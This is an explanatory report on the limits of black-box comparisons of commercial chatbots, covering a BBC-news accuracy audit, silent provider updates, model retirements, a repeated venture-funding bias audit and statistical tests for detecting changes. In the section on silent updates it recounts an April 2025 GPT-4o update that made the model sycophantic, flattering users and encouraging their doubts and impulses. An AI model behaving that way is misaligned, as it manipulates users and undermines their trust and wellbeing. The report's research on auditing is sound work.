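# Black-box comparisons of commercial AI systems: what they can show and why they do not rank products

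## What is compared when commercial AI systems are tested from outside

In a black-box test of an AI system, the tester sees only what goes into the system and what comes out. Public comparisons of commercial chatbots usually take this form. A researcher, journalist or regulator sends the same questions to products from companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, mostly leaves the providers' settings unchanged, scores the answers and publishes the scores side by side. The resulting table records how particular systems answered questions in one form, on particular dates and over a particular connection, when scored by one rule. This is narrower than a ranking of products, which many readers take it to be.

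Outsiders can seldom study a commercial AI system except through its inputs and outputs. *Language-Models-as-a-Service* (La Malfa, Petrov and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a company keeps a language model (a program trained to produce text) on servers it chooses and sells access by subscription or by use. Customers send text and get text back, but they cannot inspect the model's internal state and learn little about its design or training data. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set by training, and anyone with the hardware can then run and examine those models. But the strongest models were available only as a service in 2023, and still are.

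### What produces the answer

The text a tester gets back comes from a served system, meaning everything between the question and the answer. That system includes the model, the provider's hidden instructions (the system prompt), filters that screen requests and replies, tools such as web search, routing that decides which model or machine handles a request, and the hardware.

Hidden instructions alone can differ a good deal between systems. xAI instructs its chatbot Grok that its knowledge is continuously updated, with no strict cutoff. Anthropic tells its chatbot Claude the date its knowledge ends and instructs it to warn users who ask about later events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares these two published prompts but could not include those for OpenAI's and Google's systems, because the companies had not released them.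 The paper draws no causal conclusion from the contrast, because the companies' training data, search indexes and tools also differ.

The same model can score differently depending on which company hosts it. *IB2* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), a paper by employees of the AI company Iterate.ai, tested identical model weights at two hosting companies on 128 office tasks. The score was 26.12 at the first host and 62.25 at the second. A later check showed that the first host refused requests with more than four images, though the test's request format called for thirteen. The second host cut answers off at 32,768 tokens (word fragments), though it advertised eight times as many. Each host was tested only once, so the paper has no estimate of how much the scores would change on a repeat. For closed models, *IB2* takes a stricter position than is usual. It concludes that only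 served systems can be scored, not the model alone, because an outsider cannot fix the route, the numerical precision and the request limits all at once.

### Names and default settings

A tester requests a model by sending the provider its name, or identifier. Some identifiers are snapshots, which are meant to denote one fixed model. Others are aliases, which the provider may point to a newer model over time. The two are hard to tell apart by name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* gives `claude-sonnet-4-5` as an example of an alias, for a snapshot whose name ends in a date. But `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is a snapshot, because Anthropic changed its naming scheme with that generation. Google sorts its names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. A stable name points to a model that "usually" stays the same, while `gemini-flash-latest` switches to a new model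 with every release. OpenAI's `chat-latest` also changes models over time, though OpenAI's *Changelog* calls it a snapshot.

Even a true snapshot does not fix the whole system. Anthropic keeps each snapshot's weights constant but may change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them, and it acknowledges that these changes occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. A silent update is a change in behaviour that the provider does not tie to a public version and date.

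Default settings are the values that apply when the user chooses nothing. They cover randomness (usually called temperature, where zero is the least random), reasoning effort (roughly how much work the model does before it answers), and the tools the model may use. In a chat product, the available models can also depend on the user's plan. For example, when OpenAI brought GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT in July 2026, free users did not get it. A tester who keeps the defaults is testing the provider's choice of one configuration among several.

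### An audit of chatbots as news sources

The audit by Suzgun and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, is a good example because it is large, careful and open about its limits. It ran from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day the team collected the top fifteen articles from each of six regional BBC services: US & Canada in English, Afrique in French, and the Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. These services have their own journalists and do not simply translate an English feed. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from each region's articles, in the language of the source. Each question included the current date and tested a detail such as a figure, a place or the wording of a quotation. It had five answer options. The wrong options were near misses, and the position of the correct answer rotated.

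Six systems answered the same 2,100 questions in parallel, each with its provider's own web search switched on, for a total of 12,600 answers. A program extracted the chosen letter from each answer. If it could not find one, it resubmitted the question up to three times, and counted the answer as wrong if there was still no letter.

| System | All regions (%) | US & Canada (%) | Hindi (%) | False premises (%) |
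|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | 96.6 | 90.0 | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 86.0 | 70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 96.0 | 88.0 | 55 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 95.7 | 82.0 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 88.6 | 75.4 | 19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | 74.3 | 54.6 | not tested |

Every system did worst in Hindi, where the average score was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five regions. Part of the gap came from the subjects BBC Hindi covers, since local news and education are harder for these systems in any language, but a gap remained among questions on the same subjects. The main problem was search. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, GPT-5 found an English-language industry site and answered 10%, while the BBC Hindi article gave 7%. Across all regions, 71.5% of the errors came from finding nothing useful or finding a related source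 with different details.

For the last column, the team altered one fact in each of 100 English questions, spread over four days, and gave them to four systems. The systems scored between 19% and 70% on these questions, compared with between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions from the same days. The altered questions had a sixth option, such as "None of the above", and the score was in effect the rate at which a system chose it. One question gave the age at which "Jesse Jackson Jr." had died and asked for his birth name, but it was his father who had died. A system that silently corrected the error and gave the father's birth name would have lost the mark. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises and Grok 4 only 59%, yet Grok 4 scored higher, so a higher score did not necessarily mean that a system had noticed more errors.

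Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They did not compare the systems with human readers. All their requests came from servers in the United States, which may have pushed searches towards English sources. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, so a provider that respects the restriction may be at a disadvantage; Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude in none. The system that wrote the questions finished first by about a dozen questions in 2,100, and they warn against reading much into gaps of that size.

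Suzgun, Shen and colleagues also tested the effect of the answer options. On 6 April they asked one day's questions with and without the options, and average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% without them. The paper describes the order of the systems as identical in both forms, but the audit's project page, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, shows Claude second with options and fourth without them. With options, Claude led the next two systems by a single question out of 150, so these figures are weak evidence for either a real reversal or a stable order. Gemini 3 Pro came top in both forms on a reduced set of 100 questions that left out Hindi, the hardest region. It is unclear which model was running under that name in April, because a thread on Google's developer forum, *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, had set 9 March as the deadline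 for switching.

Nobody can now repeat the February test on the same six systems. Google lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview as shut down. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the GPT-4o mini search model in July 2026 and plans to shut down the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December.

### A notation for scores

A score from such a test depends on at least six things, and it helps to write them out:

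**S(s; t, a, c, f, r)**

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the February audit |
|---|---|---|
| s | served system | one of six, for example the one behind `gpt-5` |
| t | date | 9 to 22 February 2026 |
| a | access route | programming interface (API), from US servers |
| c | settings | provider's web search on; temperature zero where possible |
| f | frame, the form of the task | dated question with five options, in the source's language |
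| r | rubric, the rule for marks | right letter scores; no readable letter after retries counts as wrong |

The 85.0 for GPT-5 is the value of S when every entry in the right-hand column is filled in. Like most audits, this one varied s and held the other five roughly fixed. That design is sound because it gives all the systems the same test, but it also means the main table doesn't show what happens when one of the five changes.

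Whoever publishes a product ranking makes a claim about exactly that. Let U be the set of combinations of t, a, c, f and r that matter to users. To rank product A above product B is to claim that

S(A; t, a, c, f, r) > S(B; t, a, c, f, r) for every combination in U.

One weaker standard is a higher average over U, weighted by how often people encounter each combination. The audit does not include those weights, so someone would have to supply them.

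The side experiments show how easily the order can change. With web search on, Grok 4 beat GPT-5 on the US & Canada questions by about eight points. When the team switched search off and changed nothing else, the order reversed, with GPT-5 at about 58% and Grok 4 at about 51%. The reversal matters to someone who plans to run either model without search. It is no reason to prefer GPT-5 for news, because few people would want a news assistant that cannot search, and search being off may not be a value of c that belongs in U at all. The order also changed with language, a more ordinary condition. Grok 4 led Gemini 3 Flash by one question out of 350 in English and trailed it by fourteen in Hindi.

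### Three levels of claim

The weakest claim a tester can make is that the outputs differed, and the saved answers are enough to establish it. On 9 February, GPT-5 gave ten percent for the Indian sailors, while the figure in the BBC article was seven percent. Later updates to GPT-5 do not change what it answered that day.

"These systems differ under these conditions" is a claim about S with the last five entries fixed. Supporting it requires enough questions and an estimate of how much a score varies by chance. The claim that GPT-5 differs from the leaders is well supported, because it trailed Gemini 3 Flash by more than ten points over fourteen days, while its own daily score typically varied by about three. It is unclear whether the gap of a dozen questions between Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 is more than chance. For such close cases, a table should give a rank interval, which is the range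 of ranks consistent with the data.

"This product is better" is a claim about U, and a single audit rarely supports it. Some of this audit's results partly do. Among the five newer systems, GPT-5 came last in all six regions and again on false premises, so its weakness on this kind of news question with search switched on was not limited to one language. Suzgun and colleagues go further when they link the result to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and call the most widely used chatbot the least accurate frontier model in their evaluation. They had queried `gpt-5` through the API, two months after OpenAI released GPT-5.2. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a Stanford HAI summary for general readers by two of the same researchers, likewise describes the six systems as "user-facing" chatbots. What ChatGPT's users saw that fortnight is a separate question. It is hard to answer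 from outside because, as *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) points out, providers generally do not disclose which version the chat product uses.

Black-box tests are still useful. Most people never change a default, so a test that leaves the provider's choices in place comes closer to their experience than a test of the model alone. Suzgun and colleagues kept each provider's own search for this reason, and testing the models alone would have missed most of the errors they found. Black-box tests are also a good way to show that a failure exists. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), an article on AI tools for lawyers, treats failure rates measured from outside as lower bounds, because some failures leave no trace in the output. But a measured rate is a lower bound only if the rubric never marks a defensible answer wrong, and in the audit it sometimes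 did. Grok 4 calculated from season-by-season figures that the television series *Dawson's Creek* had averaged 4.95 million viewers, chose "five million", and was marked wrong because the BBC article gave "about six million".

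## How providers change a system after it has been tested

A provider can keep changing a system after it has been tested, often under the same name, so the notation for a score includes the date. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, group these changes by layer. At the model layer, the provider trains the model further or stores its weights at lower numerical precision to reduce computation. The system layer covers hidden instructions, filters, search, tools, routing and the amount of computation a request may use. Surface changes affect the product a person sees, such as when a chat service switches models mid-conversation. Regulation deals mainly with the model layer, although many changes after release happen at the other layers.

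### Changes under an unchanged name

Companies have described several of these changes themselves, mostly after users complained. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how GPT-4o's weights changed while its name stayed the same. The model received five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT, each with new training. An update in April 2025 made it sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began releasing this version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Someone who put the same questions to "GPT-4o" every day that week would have tested the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and then the old model again.

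Whether the tester noticed would have depended on the questions, and a quiz about facts might have shown no change at all. OpenAI's evaluations before the launch generally looked good, and the users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. OpenAI admits that it did not proactively announce the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, came on 29 April, when the rollback was already under way.

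Defaults and hidden instructions can lower quality while the weights stay fixed. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about the company's programming tool to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long pauses at high effort made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
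- From 26 March to 10 April, a fault kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for more than an hour.
- On 16 April, a new hidden instruction told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Someone testing Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code during those seven weeks could have encountered five different configurations. None of the three changes affected the API. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and the new instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing.

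Filters can change too, and the cause may lie outside the company. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred access for foreign nationals, and that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July. For 19 days, nobody outside Anthropic could have repeated a test of Fable 5 through the company's public services. Facchini's *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that the model returned with the same weights but a new safety filter. A test from early June that counted refusals would therefore need repeating.

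Search caused most of the errors in the February news audit, so a provider could also shift its score on such a test considerably by changing its search index, without changing the model.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises Anthropic's technical report on three overlapping faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and wants customers to get the same quality from each. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. A misconfiguration on the Google chips corrupted some output from three models, and a compiler fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

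A fault that affects a minority of requests can matter in a close comparison. If the misrouted requests scored ten points lower than the rest, the average would fall by 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points, more than twice the gap between the top two systems in the February audit.

Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one of the faults from 5 August to 4 September, but the entry describing it appeared on 9 September, so a tester working in August could not have consulted it. Anthropic denies ever lowering quality on purpose in response to demand. Intent matters for judging the company's conduct, but the fault would have made a tester's scores just as wrong if it had been deliberate.

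### Version drift and product drift

Facchini, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, distinguishes version drift from product drift. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider serves it differently. The Claude Code changes, the new filter on Fable 5 and the hardware faults are all examples. In product drift, the provider gives the name to another model or withdraws the model altogether. The GPT-4o update is harder to classify. OpenAI presented it as a new version of one model but had retrained the weights, which makes it closer to product drift on Facchini's definition.

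Some product drift is routine. Abraham and Bucknall tracked ten documented releases under the name `deepseek-chat` over nineteen months. Google released `gemini-3.7-flash` on 13 August 2026 and began sending requests for it to `gemini-3.8-flash` on 8 October. DeepSeek and Google recorded these changes in their public release notes, so they were not strictly silent updates. But a customer who kept requesting the old name and never read the notes could easily have missed them.

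Version drift is harder to date. OpenAI warns in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which may change the same model's output. Facchini found no document giving the date of such a change for the models in the study.

Companies at least give a date when they retire a model, though sometimes with less notice than they promise in their policies. Facchini examined the public documents of five model companies and one host, Together AI, on 29 October 2026.

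| Company | Stated notice for generally available models | What happened to a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months' notice, shutdown due 14 January 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months' notice, retired 31 May 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still available |
| Google | none for stable versions | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months' notice, shut down 1 June 2026 |
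| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | DeepSeek-V3.1: withdrawn from the route used in the study on 14 May 2026 |

Facchini could compare policy with practice in only two cases, OpenAI and Mistral, and both companies gave half the notice their policies stated. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Two cases are too few to show a general habit. The contracts are stronger evidence, because none that Facchini read guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or that the company will announce changes to it. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately.

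A retired model sometimes remains available from another host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. A tester could repeat an old test during those 143 days, but only through a different host. The office-task comparison by Stenstrom and colleagues showed that identical weights can score very differently at two hosts.

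### What outsiders can verify

Abraham and Bucknall examined how well an outsider can track these changes using public documents and ordinary API access. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts. The average company earned 44% of the available points. OpenAI had the highest total, 23 out of 37, and Meta the lowest, 8.

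| What the company offers | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented name that stays fixed to one snapshot | 5 |
| A public map from aliases to current snapshots | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot | 1, in part |
| A way to link a response to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 |

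The zero in the last row is the most important result. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives detailed scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The report does not link these names to the API's, so a customer cannot tell which dated snapshot produced the published figures. Even if the names matched, the name returned with a response is only the company's own statement of what it ran. It doesn't prove that the weights, hidden instructions and filters are those of the system the company evaluated.

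Companies disclose even less about their chat products. None of the seven with both an API and a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot runs. Eight of the nine companies keep a changelog, but these changelogs cover launches and prices much more consistently than changes in the behaviour of existing models.

Better records are technically possible. Together AI is the only host in the sample that publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash (a code computed from its contents) and keeps old versions available. A tester who records the hash can later request the same version, but must still trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies.

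Six of the nine companies also have terms of use that may discourage outside testing. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit using the service for benchmarking. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict using their services to build competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that such clauses could plausibly extend to benchmarking. They point out that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in July 2025 under such a clause, and that press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. But because OpenAI is a direct competitor, the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a journalist or a university.

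One person scored the companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence behind each score but did not rescore the companies independently. The scorecard measures public disclosure, so a low score is not evidence that a company changes its models more often than others or keeps worse internal records.

### One audit repeated after a year

To measure how much results change in practice, Facchini ran the same audit three times over thirteen months, making 248,400 API calls in all. In each call, Facchini asked a model to act as a venture capitalist, read a short start-up pitch, and decide whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. The 36 names suggested different genders and origins. Three of the universities were elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three were less prestigious (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin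 Institute of Technology). The combinations gave 216 founder profiles, and testing each one 25 times took 5,400 calls per model in each run.

The main result is the elite premium, the extra money that a model gives to founders from elite universities. Facchini reports it as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts:

**d = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) / standard deviation**

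By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one. Facchini takes no position on whether the premium is unfair, since an investor might reasonably value an elite degree. The study needed an effect large enough to track over time.

The first round tested four models on 14 September 2025. A year later, only OpenAI's `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` was still available over the same route. Its premium had fallen from d = 0.47 (16,950 euros) to d = 0.37 (12,966 euros). The extra money for founders with French names had fallen from 0.30 to zero, and the penalties for having studied in China or Britain had shrunk.

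The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as a separate observation. If every call counts, the fall in the elite premium is statistically significant. But the 5,400 calls use only 36 names, and calls about the same founder tend to resemble one another. To learn whether a result would hold for other names, the analyst has to treat each name as one observation, which leaves much less evidence. Facchini measured nine effects, and also had to correct for the chance that one of them would look significant by luck. When names were the unit and this correction was applied, no single effect had changed significantly. A joint test of all nine did find a difference between the two years (p = 0.005), so the pattern as a whole had changed, but the data can't show which part of it did.

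A third run on 18 October 2026, five weeks after the second, gives some idea of how much results ordinarily vary. GPT-4.1's elite premium was 0.38, almost the same as in September. The change over the year was about ten times as large as the change over those five weeks, but that ratio comes from a single repeat and has a very small denominator. For three of the nine effects, including the one for female founders, the five-week change was at least half as large as the change over the year.

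The prompts cannot explain the difference, because the 2025 and 2026 files are byte-for-byte identical. Facchini could not determine whether OpenAI had changed how it served the same model or had substituted another model under the same name. In 2025 the software did not save the model name returned with each answer, and OpenAI's billing history no longer goes back that far, so the program code is the only evidence that those answers came from GPT-4.1.

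The change was also modest. GPT-4.1 favoured graduates of elite universities in both 2025 and 2026, but a 2025 estimate of the exact size of that premium, or a warning about a preference for French names, would have been less reliable by 2026.

### Successors and a five-week repeat

When a company retires a model, its customers usually move to the successor and may assume the old audit still applies. Facchini tested this assumption on four pairs of models.

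| Company | Older model: d | Older model: gap in euros | Successor: d | Successor: gap in euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37 | 12,966 | 0.34 | 24,987 |
| Google | 0.42 | 32,141 | 0.41 | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 31,421 | 0.77 | 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 24,084 | 0.51 | 19,691 |

The overall pattern of effects differed between the two models in every pair. On the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after the strictest correction. OpenAI's two models answered on the same day, but the two measurements for Google, DeepSeek and Mistral were a year apart, so the passage of time may account for part of the difference in those pairs.

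The gap in euros and d can change in opposite directions. Mistral's d more than doubled while its gap in euros fell, because d is the gap divided by the variation in the amounts, and the new model's amounts varied much less. OpenAI's d fell while its gap in euros rose.

DeepSeek's premium for elite founders also shifted from the amount awarded towards the decision to fund. The older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about 30,000 euros more. In its successor, the gap in funding rates was 33 points, while the gap in amounts among funded founders fell to about 9,400 euros. An auditor who looked only at those amounts would have recorded an improvement.

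Five models ran in both September and October 2026 under unchanged names. The brackets show 95% intervals based on individual calls.

| Model | 14 September | 18 October |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.77 [0.72, 0.83] | 0.84 [0.78, 0.89] |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 [0.66, 0.77] | 0.88 [0.82, 0.93] |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.51 [0.46, 0.57] | 0.57 [0.52, 0.63] |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 [0.32, 0.42] | 0.38 [0.33, 0.43] |
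| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 [0.29, 0.40] | 0.17 [0.12, 0.22] |

Ranking these models by bias, measured by d, would have put DeepSeek first in September and Claude first in October. Their intervals overlap on both dates, so neither placing would have had much support. The other three models kept their order. The ranking also depends on the unit. Adding the changes that Facchini reports to the September gaps gives October gaps of about 81,000 euros for DeepSeek and 71,000 for Claude, so DeepSeek would have stayed first in a ranking by money, while GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen from third to fifth.

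Claude's increase is better established than its change in rank. The increase held up in the name-level analysis and after correction, and the model name returned with the answers had not changed. But part of the October run went much faster than the rest, and the amounts varied more than in September. With only one repeat per model, Facchini could not tell whether the increase was lasting or noise. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved, but it had already risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of the September run, which suggests an unstable model more than a change by the provider.

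Despite these changes, the elite premium was positive in all sixteen runs of the original pitch. In October, Facchini also tried six different pitches on six models. The premium was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Even within one model, the size of the premium varied a good deal from pitch to pitch.

### When a result expires

Facchini builds a theory of "evidence anchoring" from these findings, in which an audit result is valid for as long as it accurately describes what the audited name returns. How long that lasts depends partly on who controls the model. An organisation that runs downloaded weights on its own machines decides when they change, so it can keep an old audit valid by not changing them. A customer who rents a model cannot control when it changes.

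When a provider replaces a model, a flaw peculiar to that model may disappear, but a bias that many models share, perhaps because their makers trained them on similar data, will probably remain. Many models share the elite premium, and the models in the study were rented. Facchini argues that in this situation the bias persists while the evidence about any particular model goes out of date.

The study tested only this combination, which was a favourable case because Facchini chose the elite premium for being large and present in every model. Its persistence is therefore weak evidence about biases in general. The apparent preference for French names, for instance, did not last in GPT-4.1. Facchini also worked out the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, so he describes the first two studies as a check on whether the data fit the theory, not as a confirmatory test.

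New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use AI in hiring to have an outside auditor check the tools for bias. According to Facchini, the result can serve as evidence for up to a year. The law doesn't cover venture screening, but its one-year limit can still be compared with how long models stay available. By 1 June 2026, three of the four models from September 2025 were no longer available through the route used in the audit. With a one-year certificate for any of those three, an employer could have kept presenting the audit for more than three months after losing access to the model. The providers' stated notice periods are also all much shorter than a year.

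### When to test again

Facchini proposes auditing a model again when it changes instead of on a fixed schedule. The triggers would be a retirement notice, a redirect, or a change in the fingerprint, a code that some providers return with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. Providers would have to announce changes and state in every response which version produced it. Auditors could also test a company's successive models as a group, which suits a bias that persists from one model to the next.

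Such triggers would work well for product drift, but they would have been less useful for detecting the main result of Facchini's study, because OpenAI announced no dated change to GPT-4.1 between the two September runs. Claude's five-week increase also came without any change in the reported model name. Retesting at a fixed interval is still useful for catching changes like these, though a year looks too long. Facchini recommends that organisations continuously check the models they rent.

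Abraham and Bucknall propose duties that depend on the kind of change. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in its answers to a large set of standard prompts would require the company to update its documentation. A change to a component such as a filter or a hidden instruction would require disclosure within a set time. The disclosure rule would have covered the Claude Code instruction and the new filter on Fable 5. It would have helped less with the hardware faults of 2025, since a company can't disclose a fault until it has found it.

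They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and warn that companies might tune their models to the standard prompts while behaviour changes on other prompts. They also want legal protection for researchers who benchmark these systems in good faith, to make outside checks easier.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, suggest that a business write down what it needs from a model and test each kind of risk separately before accepting an update. A company that uses AI to write software might require more than 95% of database code to pass its tests, every structured file to have the right format, and no security violations. Separate thresholds prevent a better average from hiding a failure in one area. This works if the customer chooses when to upgrade. If the provider changes a rented model without asking, the customer can only react, for example by rewriting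 prompts or switching to another model.

In a trial with 25 prompts, Chishti and colleagues saw a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one test the next. They took this as a sign of an unannounced change in the infrastructure. But they ran each prompt only three to five times and also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance could explain the failure just as well.

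## Detecting an unannounced change from outside

When a system's answers differ between two days, as they did in the trial by Chishti and colleagues, a tester has to tell a real change from chance. Statisticians call this a two-sample problem: could two sets of outputs have come from the same distribution? The distribution here is the full range of answers a system might give to a set of prompts, with a probability for each. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set the problem up for AI services as a choice between two hypotheses:

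**H₀: P = Q** (nothing changed)

**H₁: P ≠ Q** (something changed)

Q is the distribution under test and P is a reference. To learn whether a system changed during an audit, a tester takes P from the system's own answers at the start. To learn whether a hosting company has altered a published model, the tester takes P from the published weights.

Such a test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Its power is the probability that it catches a change of a given kind, and when power is low, a negative result is very little evidence that the system stayed the same. Showing that requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a change larger than a stated size. Facchini ran equivalence tests on two audits of GPT-4.1 made a year apart. The data ruled out a shift of 0.2 or more in Cohen's d for five of the nine effects, including the elite premium. They did not rule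 out a shift of 0.1 or more for any of the nine, even with thousands of calls in each round.

### Repeating a benchmark

The simplest check is to ask the same questions again and compare the scores. The total score stays the same if ten answers go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, but comparing accuracy question by question reveals the change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and found it fairly sensitive but expensive. Asking the questions once an hour for a year would cost $332 for a single model. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

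Gao and colleagues also object that such benchmarks usually record only a model's most likely answer to short questions, while most users receive longer text with some randomness in it. A change could affect that text without changing the benchmark score.

### Comparing samples of text

Their alternative, model equality testing, works on ordinary text. The tester collects several completions of each prompt from both sources and compares them in pairs, counting the positions at which two completions have the same token. If nothing has changed, a completion from the first set should resemble those in the second set as much as it resembles the others in its own. The test measures the shortfall:

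**MMD = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)**

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If two completions from the same set match at 12 positions on average, but two from different sets match at only 9, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the system has not changed, the result should be close to zero.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten completions of each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. It also detected extra training more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

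Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in summer 2024. Each endpoint was one of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, served by one hosting company. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's weights. No audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is one of Together AI's founders.

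Other researchers have had less success with the method. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the method's power to detect compressed versions of smaller models stayed below 0.2 and was usually near 0.05, which is no better than guessing at the usual false-alarm rate. The same paper found large distances between copies of one model running on different software, and concluded that the method can't be fully trusted. This sensitivity to software is a serious problem for anyone accusing a host of swapping models, but it matters less to a tester who only wants to know whether the served system has changed, since the software is part of that system.

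Differences in text also only partly reflect differences in quality. On a set of programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints accounted for about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap.

### Tracking log probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. A log probability is the natural logarithm of such a probability, so a certainty is 0, 50% is −0.69, and 1% is −4.6. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the text. These give much more information than the text alone, which shows only the token the software picked.

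Chauvin and colleagues send a prompt consisting of the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities. The values fluctuate slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches of varying size, so the method compares averages over many requests:

**S = (1/n) × Σ |average log probability of token i before − average log probability of token i after|**

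Here n is the number of different tokens that appear in the lists. If a token is missing from one response, the method gives it the lowest value in that response, because its true value cannot be higher.

Suppose a tester sends four requests before an audit and four after it, and each returns values for two tokens:

| Token | Four values before | Four values after | Difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
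| "Hello" | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −0.60, −0.62, −0.58, −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "It" | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.00, −1.02, −0.98, −1.00 | 0.20 |

S is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15. A permutation test shows whether that is large. If nothing changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should often produce an S at least as large. Eight responses can be split into two labeled groups of four in 70 ways. Only the real grouping and the same grouping with its labels swapped reach 0.15, so p = 2/70, or about 0.03, and the tester concludes at the 5% level that something changed. With three responses in each group, there would be only 20 groupings, and p could not fall below 0.10 however large the change. For larger samples, a program tests a random sample of the possible groupings.

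In this example, the probability of "Hello" fell from about 61% to 55%. A tester who saw only the text would need more than a thousand answers from each period to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop.

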